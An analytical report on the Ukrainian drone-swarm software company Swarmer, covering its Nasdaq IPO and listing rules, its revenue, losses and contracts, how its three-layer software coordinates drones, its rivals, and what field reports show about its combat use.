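AIRO's debut suggests that a small float doesn't automatically produce a sixfold rise, even for a fashionable company. AIRO also made drones, and it listed during a conflict in the Middle East, days after President Trump had signed orders to support the American drone industry. Public interest in drones was strong, and the shares rose 140%. AIRO raised four times as much as Swarmer, but Gulf Times reported that five investors had received 70% of the shares sold. If they kept them, the stock left for everyone else was worth $18 million at the offer price, almost the same as Swarmer's entire offering, so the larger offering may not explain AIRO's smaller rise.

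The claim that Swarmer had the best US debut since Newsmax depends on which listings one counts. Ritter's records show five other IPOs priced at $5 or more that doubled on their first day between Newsmax's debut and early February 2026. Figma's 250% was the largest gain among the four in 2025. DroneXL (2026) reported that Swarmer was 2026's best performer after two days, citing an Investor's Business Daily report based on Renaissance Capital data. The claim is therefore sound for ordinary offerings, but less certain if one includes the penny stocks that Ritter excludes, which are numerous and often jump by more. The Bloomberg data behind the Gulf Times article exclude Swarmer because they cover only companies that raised at least $50 million.

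### Nasdaq's rules for very small offerings

Before Swarmer listed, Nasdaq had tightened its rules in response to erratic trading in tiny listings. The main requirement was a minimum value of shares that the public could freely trade. This excluded shares held by directors, officers and owners of more than 10%, and any shares under resale restrictions. On the Nasdaq Capital Market, where Swarmer listed, the minimum was $5 million for companies that qualified on their profits and $15 million for those that qualified on their equity or market value.

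In March 2025 the SEC approved a rule that a company going public must meet the minimum using only the shares it sells in the offering (Federal Register, 2025). Until then it could also count shares that existing owners had registered for resale. Companies responded by using the profit test, which had a lower minimum, and that test's share of Capital Market listings rose from less than a third to almost three-quarters. On 18 December 2025 the SEC removed the lower minimum by approving a $15 million minimum for all companies, effective 30 days later (Federal Register, 2025).

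The December change didn't affect Swarmer, which was losing money and could not have used the profit test, but the March change did. Swarmer sold 3 million shares at $5 in its original offering, for a total of exactly $15 million, which suggests that Nasdaq's minimum set the size of the sale and that the company might have sold less under the old rule. At $4, the bottom of the proposed range, 3 million shares would have raised only $12 million, so Swarmer would have had to sell more. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists $4 as Nasdaq's lowest share price for a new listing, along with minimums of one million publicly held shares and 300 shareholders with standard-sized holdings.

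Nasdaq argued that companies meeting the $15 million minimum were less likely to have volatile trading. Swarmer met the minimum, and its share price rose more than tenfold in two days. The rule values shares at the offer price, so the higher a company's valuation, the smaller the stake it has to sell to qualify. It can't account for demand that appears after trading starts.

Two other rules did not affect Swarmer. Chinese companies must raise at least $25 million in an IPO, according to the legal publisher Mondaq, and Swarmer's offering would have been too small. Goodwin's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million Market Value Continued Listing Requirement* (2026) explains that, under a newer rule, a company already on the exchange faces suspension and delisting without the usual period to recover if its listed shares are worth less than $5 million. The SEC approved the rule on 22 July 2026,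 but a petition for review then put it on hold, according to Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Approves A Hard $5 Million Market Value Floor For Continued Listing*. Swarmer was worth $157 million in October, about 30 times that minimum.

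## What the accounts and contracts show

### Revenue and losses before the listing

Swarmer's revenue was $329,410 in 2024 and $309,920 in 2025. It made a net loss of $8.53 million in 2025, more than $27 for every dollar of revenue.

Most of that loss was Swarmer's operating loss for the year, the $5.12 million by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue. Another $3.49 million was a non-cash charge on convertible agreements with early investors. The two add up to slightly more than the net loss, so Swarmer must also have had about $80,000 of other income, perhaps interest on its cash.

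Under a convertible agreement, an investor pays now and receives shares later. Until then, accounting rules often treat the investor's claim as a debt, which the company has to revalue as its shares rise in value. If an investor pays $1 million for a claim on shares later worth $3 million, the company records a $2 million loss even though no money has left its account. These charges tend to grow when investors value a company more highly, and they stop once the agreements turn into shares. The operating loss, which excludes them, is therefore a better guide to what Swarmer cost to run.

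Swarmer's revenue fell sharply during 2025, which the annual figures don't show. Subtracting its published results for the first two quarters from the annual totals gives the results for the second half.

| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $110,704 | $0.7 million |
| April–June 2025 | $138,206 | $1.6 million |
| July–December 2025 | $61,010 | $6.2 million |
| January–March 2026 | $20,325 | $4.5 million |
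| April–June 2026 | $216,413 | $7.3 million |

Revenue in the second half of 2025 was about a quarter of what it was in the first half. The decline was well under way when Swarmer announced its plan to go public.

### Dependence on one customer

Almost all of Swarmer's revenue before the listing came from one customer, Smart Machinery Solutions, and Swarmer does not expect it to order again. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Swarmer attributed the drop in revenue to the "wind-down of service-related deferred revenue" from its historically largest customer in Ukraine. Deferred revenue is money a customer has paid in advance, which the company counts as revenue only as it does the work.

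So at least part of Swarmer's early revenue came from services, not from the software licences its plans depend on. Revenue from 2024 and 2025 is a poor basis for a forecast in either direction, because it came from a customer that was leaving and gives little indication of how many drone makers will pay for licences.

If Smart Machinery Solutions had stopped buying, Swarmer's $216,413 of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came almost entirely from other customers. The amount is small, but it would be the first sign in the accounts that Swarmer can replace that buyer.

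### Cash, spending and financial controls

Before it listed, Swarmer disclosed a going-concern doubt, a formal warning that a company may lack the money to keep operating for a year. Its $9.3 million in cash at the end of 2025 would have covered almost two years of operating losses at that year's rate. But operating expenses rose from $800,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $4.5 million in the first quarter of 2026. At the 2026 rate of spending, the cash would have lasted about six months.

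Barchart's *Swarmer Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* attributes the increase to the consultants and professional services needed to become a public company, and to more spending on engineering and product development. Operating expenses then rose to nearly $7.5 million in the second quarter. According to *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million*, about $5.66 million of this was administrative and commercial spending, roughly three times the $1.81 million spent on research and development. Some of the total was pay in shares, which uses no cash.

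The IPO removed the immediate danger of running out of money. Swarmer had $25.3 million in cash at the end of June, and Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that management expected to have enough money for at least the next twelve months.

That money came from investors. Swarmer's cash rose by $1.8 million between the end of March and the end of June, but the company had raised $8.8 million by selling new shares to its broker, so it used about $7 million during the quarter. At that rate, $25.3 million would last less than eleven months. Share sales brought in a further $17.9 million by 10 August, extending this to about a year and a half. Some of the $7 million may have gone on late bills for the IPO, in which case the money would last longer.

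Swarmer also disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls, the procedures a company uses to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. One common control is to have one person approve a payment and another record it, which is difficult for a start-up with only a few finance staff. Weak controls make it more likely that a mistake goes unnoticed, but they do not mean that the published figures are wrong.

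Swarmer's quarterly revenue is so small that recording 1,000 basic licences in the wrong quarter would shift more revenue than it reported for all of April to June. US law gives emerging growth companies up to five years after listing before an outside auditor must report on these controls.

### How a licence becomes revenue

Swarmer charges drone makers for each drone that carries its software, at published prices of $250 to $6,000 per licence. This spares Swarmer the cost of factories and parts, but it earns licence revenue only when its customers build drones and use the software.

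Swarmer typically records licence revenue when the customer activates the software, according to Barchart's account of the first-quarter call. Suppose a manufacturer orders 1,000 licences at $250 each, pays $100,000 in advance and activates 200 of them by the end of the quarter. The contract is worth $250,000, but Swarmer records $50,000 in revenue for the quarter. The other $50,000 of the advance is deferred revenue, and the remaining $150,000 of the contract depends on future activations and payments.

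A growing company with this model can sign large contracts and still report very little revenue for a while. If a customer activates thousands of drones at once, the company can also have a very good quarter followed by a poor one. Management warned investors about both possibilities in May.

Swarmer's revenue depends as much on the price of each licence as on the number of drones. The small attack drones Ukraine uses most cost a few hundred dollars each, so a $6,000 licence makes sense only for much larger or more expensive aircraft. Even the $250 licence would add substantially to the cost of a cheap drone. If Swarmer's growth comes mainly from inexpensive models, it will need to sell many licences.

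### The $16.3 million of firm commitments

The main evidence for future revenue is $16.3 million of what Swarmer calls firm commitments. These are signed contracts that it expects to turn into revenue over the next 12 to 24 months. The total is almost 53 times its 2025 revenue.

| Price per licence | Licences needed for $16.3 million |
|---|---|
| $250 | 65,200 |
| $6,000 | about 2,720 |

These totals assume that the contracts cover only licences, and any payments for engineering or support would lower both. The true number probably lies well inside the range, because different drones need different versions of the software. Either end is possible in a country whose factories make millions of drones a year, but 65,200 activations would require high-volume production by several manufacturers, or one very large one, and 2,720 would require customers willing to pay thousands of dollars per aircraft.

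Calling the $16.3 million "firm" is generous, because Swarmer's customers can change, delay or cancel their orders, so a signed contract does not guarantee the full amount. US accounting rules have a stricter measure of contracted revenue not yet earned, called remaining performance obligations, which generally excludes work that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. The $16.3 million is Swarmer's own measure, and it may not all qualify under the stricter one.

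Swarmer also reported $16.8 million in memoranda of understanding, which usually describe what two companies hope to do together without obliging either to do it. A memorandum may show that a manufacturer is interested enough to discuss quantities and prices, and some lead to orders. The two figures total $33.1 million, but just over half of that is not covered by a purchase contract.

### The SkyKnight order and Meta Bureau

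The clearest example of a large licence order is for SkyKnight drones. *Swarmer Raises $17.3M in IPO, Reports Q1 Net Loss*, a brief summary of the company's announcements, describes an initial $2.86 million contract for more than 16,000 licences, with options that could add $10.4 million.

The price works out to no more than $179 per licence, well below the published minimum of $250. This suggests that Swarmer has to charge less to get its software onto drones in large numbers, although a discount is not surprising for an order of this size and the licences may cover only some of the software's functions. At the SkyKnight price, the $16.3 million of firm commitments would require about 91,000 licences, 40% more than at $250.

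The initial order is worth more than nine times Swarmer's revenue for 2025. The options are less certain because the customer does not have to buy more. At the same price per licence, $10.4 million would cover another 58,000 drones. A customer is unlikely to order that many before seeing how the first 16,000 perform.

Very little of the order can have become revenue by the end of June. Swarmer's revenue from all customers in the first half of 2026 was $236,738, about 8% of the initial contract's value. Even if all of it came from SkyKnight licences, it would account for only about 1,300 of them.

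Swarmer has also licensed its software to Meta Bureau. These licences may cover some of the same aircraft as the licences for SkyKnight drones, because the company that signs a contract may not be the one whose name is on the drone. Adding the two together could therefore count some drones twice. The $16.3 million may already include both sets of licences, so adding either to it could also double count.

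### What arrived in 2026

Swarmer expected much of the $16.3 million to arrive as revenue in 2026. If it earned the full amount evenly over 24 months, the slower end of its estimate, it would report about $2 million a quarter. Over 12 months, it would report about $4.1 million a quarter. Its actual revenue was $20,325 in the first quarter and $216,413 in the second, which is about a tenth of the slower pace.

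Second-quarter revenue was 57% higher than a year earlier, but the first quarter had been so weak that first-half revenue was still 5% lower than in the first half of 2025.

Outside forecasts were also too high. According to FXEmpire, analysts had expected second-quarter revenue of $1.02 million, almost five times what Swarmer reported. Few analysts follow a company of this size, so the forecast may come from only one or two of them.

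Management says the accounts lag behind the business. Before turning to the results on the first-quarter call, Alex Fink, the president and US chief executive, told investors that "context here is important" and began by explaining how software companies that work with hardware makers record revenue, according to a MarketBeat (2026) transcript. Management gave a similar explanation on the second-quarter call. According to Stock Analysis's summary, it said accounting treatment had limited the revenue that Swarmer could recognise from major deals.

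This is a reasonable explanation for a delay, since many of the contracts were new and customers needed time to install the software, but it is less reassuring about demand. When revenue depends on activation, low revenue means customers have activated few licences. At $250 each, the second quarter's revenue would represent fewer than 870 licences. Accounting rules can also keep a company from recording revenue for other reasons, such as doubt about whether a customer will pay, and those would be more worrying than slow installation.

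The first two quarters do not determine the full-year result. Swarmer (2026) released its third-quarter results on 10 November, in *Swarmer Reports Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results and Provides Business Update*. If "much" of the $16.3 million means at least half, the company would need about $7.9 million in the second half, more than 33 times its first-half revenue. A few large activations could in principle produce that increase, but the SkyKnight order alone could not, because activating all 16,000 licences would bring in only $2.86 million.

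### Red Cat's withdrawn target

Established drone companies can also misjudge when their revenue will arrive. Red Cat, an American drone maker that supplies the US Army, had expected revenue of $150 million to $180 million in 2026. It withdrew that target in November (Griffith, 2026, *Red Cat Pulls 2026 Revenue Target as Q3 Sales Miss*). Third-quarter sales were $11.8 million, about 70% below forecasts, while the 2026 target would have required an average of at least $37.5 million a quarter.

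Red Cat's sales shortfall shows that a drone company's own forecast can be far off even when most of the year has passed. It does not show whether customers cancelled their orders or only postponed them. Red Cat was also much better placed to forecast than Swarmer, because it sells its own aircraft and deals directly with military buyers.

Before Swarmer earns revenue, a drone maker has to win an order, find the parts, build the aircraft, install the software and activate it. A delay at any step postpones that revenue, and Swarmer controls only part of the installation. Ukraine's wartime purchasing may move faster than American procurement, which would help Swarmer. But what Ukraine buys can also change quickly as the fighting changes, and a manufacturer whose drone is no longer wanted would not need Swarmer's licences.

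Red Cat's shares fell about 25% before the market opened the morning after it reported its results. Swarmer missed its second-quarter forecast by a wider margin, 79%, but its shares fell only 3.2%, according to FXEmpire.

### The case for the business

Optimists point out that militaries are buying more drones and that one person can control only so many by hand. Fink told investors in May that manufacturers were designing new models for higher volumes and lower costs, and that software allowing one operator to direct many of them would become "increasingly essential". Swarmer can license its software to competing manufacturers, so it does not have to predict which drone will succeed. It also claims an advantage from data gathered on more than 100,000 combat missions.

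Software could turn that growth into profit. Once Swarmer has written its program and adapted it to a particular drone, installing it on another drone of the same kind costs almost nothing. A manufacturer that doubles its sales has to buy twice as many motors and batteries, while Swarmer would need few additional staff. Combat losses could also increase sales if every replacement drone needs its own licence, because customers would have to keep buying licences just to maintain the size of their fleets.

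The best evidence for this is in the second-quarter accounts. Revenue was more than ten times higher than in the first quarter, but the direct cost of supplying customers fell from about $40,000 to $33,000. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, was 84.9%, up from 59.4% a year earlier. This is what one would expect from a company moving from service work to software licences, though one quarter with so little revenue can't establish a trend.

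Management expects a gross margin of around 80% as revenue grows, because direct costs will include more engineering services. Supplying another licence may cost close to nothing, but each new customer adds integration costs.

Orders are more persuasive than general forecasts about drones. One customer has committed $2.86 million to 16,000 licences, so it presumably thinks the software is worth having, and activation of those licences would show that Swarmer can serve a manufacturer at scale. Supporters can also point to Ratel Robotics, which Swarmer has agreed to buy. Ratel has $86 million in contracts for 2026, though these are for ground robots, not Swarmer's software.

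### The case against the share price

Andrea De Vico, who writes about stocks for the investment site Seeking Alpha, rated Swarmer a "Sell" in August 2026 while accepting that its use in Ukraine had validated the software. De Vico objected that "there are no fundamentals driving the share price". Fundamentals are what normally determine a business's value, such as its sales, profits and cash.

The price record supports this. Swarmer's shares peaked in June, a few weeks after the company reported quarterly revenue of $20,325 and the permanent loss of its largest customer. They barely moved after revenue came in 79% below forecasts. The fall to about $10 by mid-October bore out De Vico's rating, but the lock-up probably ended around the same time, so the fall doesn't prove that investors had begun to look at the accounts.

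A valuation based on future growth can be reasonable even when current sales are tiny, but Swarmer needs to grow a great deal just to cover its costs. At the second quarter's rate, operating expenses come to about $30 million a year. With a gross margin of 80%, Swarmer would need about $37 million in annual revenue to break even, or roughly 150,000 licences a year at $250 each or 6,200 at $6,000.

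Even if customers activated everything they had signed for, the $16.3 million in firm commitments would leave only about $13 million after direct costs, enough for a little over five months of operating expenses at the second quarter's rate. The cash would last longer than that because those expenses include share-based pay, and Swarmer could cut spending if sales disappointed. But it plans to keep investing in research, sales and expansion into Europe and the United States, which would raise the revenue it needs.

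## How the software works, as the company describes it

Most military drones need at least one trained person each, so the number of crews limits how many an army can fly at once. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025), Serhii Kupriienko said Swarmer's software had cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. Groups in combat typically have three drones, so that is still one person per drone, and the ratio improves only if the same crew can handle more drones.

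Jamming is the other problem. A remotely piloted drone sends video and receives steering commands by radio, and it usually works out its position from satellite signals. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise, so the pilot loses the video or the drone can no longer tell where it is. A fibre-optic cable can replace the radio link, but Sam Bendett of the research organisation CNA told Defense One that cutting the cable disables a ground robot.

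Flying more drones can make the radio problem worse, because their signals also interfere with one another. According to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, planners dismissed launching several drones from uncrewed vehicles for this reason until software for managing the signals improved.

### The three layers

Swarmer divides its product into an interface for the operator, software that distributes tasks among the drones, and an operating system on each drone. It has renamed all three since its February 2026 filing. Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026) lists the names used in that filing.

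| Layer | Old name | New name | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's interface | STYX | Swarmer UI | Lets people plan missions, mark targets and authorise force |
| Coordination software | MINAS | Swarmer AI | Divides tasks among the drones and adjusts the plan |
| Operating system on the drone | TRIDENT | Swarmer OS | Encrypts and carries messages and video |

Swarmer's other software depends on Swarmer OS, which can't fly a mission on its own. Alex Fink told investors in May that Swarmer OS handles encryption, secure messages between drones and video for several viewers, but "does not include any autonomy", according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). A drone can therefore run Swarmer's software while a pilot steers it manually.

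In the company's largest announced order, Meta Bureau, a drone producer in Kyiv, bought the full set of software for some of its drones and only Swarmer OS for the others. The Meta Bureau order and the SkyKnight licences are the same contract. The $10.4 million of options would upgrade drones that already have Swarmer OS, not add tens of thousands of new ones. Fink expects the customer to upgrade once soldiers have seen the autonomous version at work. Its decision will be a test of whether users want the autonomy or just a secure radio and video system.

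Kupriienko told The Air Current, an aviation news site, that Swarmer tailors its coordination AI to the abilities and limits of each type of drone, which takes a few weeks to a few months. For example, a multicopter can hover while it waits for instructions, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving.

Swarmer also relies on other companies for some of the hardest parts. It told The Air Current that it uses outside suppliers for jam-resistant communications, navigation without satellites, and terminal guidance, which steers a drone during its final approach to a target. In 2026 it announced that it would build HIMERA radios into its next version. Fink describes poor communications as one of the three main problems drone operators face, along with coordination and reliable decisions. Swarmer's solution to the communications problem depends heavily on equipment it doesn't make. This lets customers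 choose the equipment that suits them, but it also means that good results under jamming may be due as much to the radio or navigation system as to Swarmer's software.

### A mission from plan to review

The crew sets an objective and an area for the mission instead of a separate flight path for every drone. "You just set the goals, you plan the operation," Kupriienko told The Air Current. The crew enters the plan through the interface, and the drones take off with their instructions on board.

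In the kind of mission Fink described to investors, reconnaissance drones fly ahead and send back video of the target area. The operator marks targets on the screen, and the software assigns each one to the attack drone most likely to hit it. Swarmer leaves this choice to the drones because they have more recent information about the area than a person at the other end of a weak radio link.

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, lists distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining munitions as factors in choosing a drone. The nearest drone may not have enough power to finish the job, or it may have no munitions left. Comparing these factors by hand is manageable with two drones but difficult with ten.

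On the way, the drones keep their distance from one another and find their own routes, unlike drones in a light show, which follow preprogrammed paths. The operator may transmit to them as rarely as once a minute. This gives an enemy less to detect and jam, but a drone flying at 60 km/h covers a kilometre in a minute and has to deal by itself with anything that happens between transmissions. An order to abort could also take up to a minute to go out.

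Kupriienko regards replanning as the difference between a swarm and a group of drones that merely fly together. In Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, an early interview with the founders, he said the system keeps checking what the drones have done and changes the mission when new information arrives. If one drone crashes, another may be able to take over its task. The drones need to exchange messages to do this well. If jamming cuts their links to each other and to the operator, each drone has only its last instructions and its own sensor data.

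After a strike, a drone can film the damage. The attack continues until the software recognises that the target has been destroyed, so a recognition error could waste munitions on a wreck or leave a vehicle in working order. The system has no defences and can't take evasive action under fire. Swarmer collects flight records, sensor data and crew comments to improve the software.

### Rules around the AI

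Swarmer uses AI modules for narrow jobs, such as classifying an object in a video image or choosing a path, rather than giving a whole mission to one large AI model. Ordinary rule-based software limits what the modules can do with the results. Kupriienko told Mind.ua that the model makes its choices within limits set by algorithms. The first combat version was deliberately simpler than what the team could build. It worked with only one type of drone and had what product chief Oleksandr Arapov called a "big red button", which triggered several safeguards and brought the drone home.

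Such rules can prevent many failures. A programmer can forbid a drone to fly below a certain height, come within a set distance of another drone, leave a marked area or start a task without enough battery to finish it. If the path-choosing module produces a route that breaks a rule, the surrounding software rejects it. Engineers can also test these rules one at a time. This is much harder with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions of numbers adjusted in training.

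Swarmer also claims that its design "precludes hallucinations". A hallucination usually means a fluent but false statement produced by a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The claim is reasonable in that sense, because a module that can only choose from a given set of labels or permitted routes can't produce one outside that set.

The software can still mislabel a vehicle. In a hypothetical example, a drone's camera films 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. The classifier recognises 48 of those 50 and mistakes 2% of the 950 civilian vehicles, or 19, for military ones. The software would then report 67 military vehicles and be wrong about 28% of them. When real targets are rare, even a good classifier produces many false alarms. A rule that allows attacks only on military vehicles would not stop any of these 19 errors, because the rule relies on the label.

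Rules about location have the same weakness. A drone can stay inside a set area only if it can determine its position accurately. If satellite signals fail and the backup navigation is off by 300 metres, the drone may cross the boundary while its software calculates that it is still inside. Coordination could also spread a mistake, since one drone may be given a task based on another's wrong identification.

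The claim "precludes hallucinations" is therefore true of one kind of error but misleading as a general assurance. Kupriienko was more careful when he told The Air Current that distinguishing friend from foe is a "core problem" in any engagement, with or without drones. Judging how well Swarmer handles this problem would require the classifier's error rates at night, in smoke and against decoys, and a record of how often operators rejected the targets it suggested. Operators who approve each target can catch some mistakes if the video is clear enough and they have time to look.

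### A computer for small drones

All of this software needs a computer on the drone, because a jammed drone can't send video to a distant server for processing. But the cheapest attack drones have little room, power or budget for a better processor.

On 30 July 2026, Lantronix (2026), an American maker of small computing modules, announced a collaboration with Swarmer to develop one for Group 1 drones, the US military's smallest class. Lantronix plans to adapt its existing Open-Q 6490CS. Fink said each unit would come with Swarmer OS and the company's autonomy software installed. The module would support navigation by camera, automatic target recognition and "pixel lock", which tracks a target after someone has selected it in the image.

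Lantronix gave two inconsistent figures for the improvement. In the subheading of its announcement, it promised a boost of "more than 400%" in computing power, which would mean more than five times as much as before. Its chief executive said "roughly four times", which is an increase of about 300%. Lantronix compared the module with "current platforms" without naming one, so neither figure can be checked.

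According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Edge AI Compute & SOM Platforms for Next-Generation UAV Autonomy & Robotics*, the Qualcomm chip in Lantronix's existing module can perform up to 12.5 trillion AI operations a second. If the custom version matches that and is four times as powerful as the hardware in today's drones, those drones can perform about 3 trillion. Lantronix also sells a module rated at up to 100 trillion, so the planned one is a compromise between performance and the limits of a small, cheap aircraft.

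More computing power could let a drone examine more video frames each second or run a larger recognition model. It wouldn't by itself improve the model's training data or restore a lost radio link.

A manufacturer that buys a computer with Swarmer's software already installed has less integration to do, which removes one of the delays before Swarmer can earn revenue. The computer module is also meant to comply with US restrictions on parts from certain foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, so drone makers could use it in aircraft for the US military. Fink said manufacturers would make more than seven million drones in 2026 and that all of them could run Swarmer's software.

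That was an estimate of the possible market, and Lantronix warned investors in the same announcement that the two companies might never reach a definitive agreement. In November, Unmanned Systems Technology reported that Lantronix was also working with another software company, Latent AI, on target tracking for Group 1 drones.

### The argument that data protects the business

Swarmer argues that competitors won't catch up mainly because of the data it collects in combat. Drones running its software record their combat missions, and Swarmer uses the records to improve its models. The better software attracts more military units, which fly more missions. Fink told investors that this loop is "extremely difficult to replicate" outside real combat. Swarmer also says, in a company description reproduced by MarketBeat, that it can find a problem, write a solution and try it in combat within days,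 while competitors take months or years.

Part of this is persuasive, because test ranges don't reproduce every kind of jamming, camouflage and bad weather that crews meet at the front, and engineers who hear about a failure the same day can fix it sooner. DroneXL called Swarmer's data a "genuine competitive asset", if the company's figures are accurate.

The number of missions is a poor measure of how much useful data they produced. Swarmer's total of more than 100,000 covers drones with its operating system at any degree of autonomy. A flight steered entirely by a pilot may provide useful video and radio measurements, but it can't show how well several drones divided up a task. A drone cut off by jamming may send back no data about the failure that Swarmer most needs to understand. Engineers also need to know what each record shows, such as whether the vehicle in a picture really was a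 tank.

Old data also loses value. Fink said in May that some of the drones behind Swarmer's early revenue had become less relevant, and that the company had moved towards smaller drones made in larger numbers. Since Swarmer adapts its AI to each type of aircraft, a bomber's flight records may be of little help with a small attack drone that moves differently. Images of enemy vehicles should be more useful across drone types, at least until the enemy changes its camouflage.

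The loop also depends on better software attracting more users, the step with the least public evidence. Swarmer reported a total of more than 100,000 missions in its prospectus and used the same wording in July. Because that figure is a rounded minimum, use may have grown a lot in between, but the figure doesn't show the acceleration the loop should produce.

A company can start without a large private collection of data, as Swarmer did. Kupriienko told Mind.ua that the team had trained its early model mostly on open data, plus flight records from a drone developer, and that the main difficulty was the data's quality. Ukraine has since started an effort to publish battlefield datasets for AI developers, according to DroneXL. Public images could help a newcomer train a system to recognise vehicles, but they are less likely to include what Swarmer's records should contain, such as the messages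 between drones, the tasks the software assigned and the results. Ukraine's policy therefore weakens Swarmer's advantage in recognising vehicles more than its advantage in coordinating drones.

Swarmer itself may also share its experience with others. In July 2026 it agreed to connect its swarm software with an American platform. RBC-Ukraine's *Досвід українських дронів піде на навчання ШІ для США* presented the deal as a way to use Ukrainian drone experience to train AI for the United States. Such deals could bring in money, but Swarmer's data gives it less protection against other companies if they can learn from it too.

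### Rivals with combat experience or more money

Swarmer's argument is strongest against companies that have never worked with troops at war, but several of its rivals have. Helsing, a German defence AI company, has supplied strike drones to Ukraine and raised €600 million in June 2025. Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, has also had drones in use there and raised $2.5 billion the same month, about 145 times what Swarmer raised in its IPO. Both companies make aircraft as well as software, so they can design the two together and don't have to persuade another manufacturer to install their software. However, manufacturers that would hesitate to buy from a competitor may prefer Swarmer.

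Auterion is the closest match to Swarmer because it also sells software for other companies' drones. In 2025 it won a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 drone guidance kits, built around a small computer called Skynode S. Its swarm software, Nemyx, works with the same computer, according to Auterion's *Introducing Nemyx*. DefenseMirror's *Swarm Technology to Control Attack Drones of Various Makes to be Introduced* reported that Auterion planned to bring Nemyx to Ukraine and that compatible drones can join a swarm after a software upgrade. Auterion could therefore reach many drones without installing new hardware, as Swarmer hopes to do with Lantronix.

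Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that Auterion flew at least 20 drones in one swarm during a US-led exercise, and that its founder, Lorenz Meier, said the software could support hundreds. In December 2025, Auterion released video of a strike test in Germany that combined drones from different manufacturers, as described in Army Recognition's *Auterion’s AI-Guided Swarm Drone Strike Test Signals the Future Battlefield*. An exercise is easier than combat, but these tests show that Swarmer is not the only company coordinating different makes of drone.

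Swarmer's newest rival is SWARMR, an unrelated system from the Finnish defence company Patria and the AI developer NestAI. They presented it on 2 December 2026 at a closed event in a Finnish training area (Singsit, 2026, *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland*). Its Scout drones find targets and pass the details to armed Striker drones. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, the drones use cameras to find their position, and they are supposed to keep coordinating if they lose contact with the ground.

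Closed demonstrations prove little about how a system performs against an enemy. Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026) points out that Patria has not disclosed a price or the number of drones in a swarm. It also casts doubt on whether European armies will approve software updates quickly enough for the system to keep adapting. Patria plans a joint venture with General Cherry, a Ukrainian drone maker, which could give it the battlefield experience it lacks. NestAI argues that an enemy can learn to counter a system within weeks. If that is right, recent experience matters more than a large archive, and a rival can get it by working with Ukrainian units now.

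Larger contractors are also entering the field. L3Harris is developing software that it expects will let one operator control thousands of systems (Munoz, *L3Harris' AMORPHOUS software targets drone swarm C2 capability*). Thales began flight trials of its own single-operator system in 2026 (Aviation Week, *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*). Both companies already sell to the governments that Swarmer hopes to win as customers.

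Simple coordination may not need much battlefield data. RUSI considers it "not technically challenging" to give a salvo of drones under one operator some ability to respond to threats automatically. Swarmer's data should matter more in harder tasks, such as replanning an attack with different kinds of drone while the radio links keep failing. Testers could compare rival software fairly by running it on the same aircraft, with the same task and jamming, and recording how many people, drones and munitions each system needed.

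Integration may protect Swarmer from competitors better than its data does. A manufacturer that has spent months fitting Swarmer's software to a drone and training crews to use it would have to repeat much of that work to switch suppliers. This advantage grows with every model that goes into production, but Auterion has the same advantage on drones that already carry its computers.

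## What field reports show about combat use and human control

### What counts as a combat mission

Swarmer's most quoted figure is its total of more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine. The company's prospectus counts missions flown by drones equipped with its software "at varying degrees of autonomy". Even a flight that a pilot steers entirely by hand counts. The total gives a rough idea of how much crews use the software, but not of how often several drones attacked together. It is also unclear whether three drones flying as a group count as one mission or three.

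Company documents date combat use from 2023 in some places and from April 2024 in others. Perhaps a few trials took place in 2023, before anyone kept a regular count. Swarmer now uses the later date when it gives its mission total. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, wrote in September that the software had supported more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, many of them under persistent jamming. Alex Fink is Swarmer's co-founder, so the company is repeating its own figure.

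Serhii Kupriienko told Defense One in September 2025 that soldiers had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software. That is roughly 4,100 a month over the 17 months from April 2024. In mid-October, Euromaidan Press put the total at over 82,000. Growing from there at 4,100 a month, the total would have passed 100,000 in late February 2026, shortly before the listing, and reached nearly 130,000 by the end of September. Both estimates are consistent with the "more than 100,000" that Swarmer used in March and September.

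The rise of 12,000 missions between the two autumn figures looks much faster, but the interval may have been longer than it appears because interviews can take weeks to be published. If Swarmer had kept adding 12,000 missions a month, the total would have passed 200,000 by September 2026, and a listed company would have had good reason to announce that.

### A Ukrainian officer's account

The best independent account of group attacks is Alistair MacDonald's September 2025 report for The Wall Street Journal, also published by To Vima as *AI-powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*. MacDonald's main source, an unnamed senior Ukrainian officer, said his unit had used Swarmer's technology more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight together.

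Ukrainian forces first used the technology to lay mines, around the autumn of 2024, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. In a typical attack on a trench, one drone looks for the enemy position and maps a route, and two others follow with bombs. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), a summary of the report, describes the bombing drones as large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench line.

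If all 70,000 operations in Swarmer's total at the time had been group attacks, about 700 units would have had to match the officer's figure, or more than 230 if each of the three drones were counted separately. The officer's unit may have used the software less than others, or he may have counted only some kinds of flight. But the gap is so wide that most of the 70,000 were probably flights with a single drone or with little autonomy. The dates also suggest this, since Swarmer's count begins several months before the first mine-laying mission that the Journal describes.

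An officer who runs such missions can establish that they happen, how many people they need and what those people do. His account is weaker evidence about other units, and he may leave out failures that would interest the enemy. He did disclose that at some stage the drones had exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. MacDonald gave no figures for how many attacks hit their targets or how the results compared with those of ordinary pilots.

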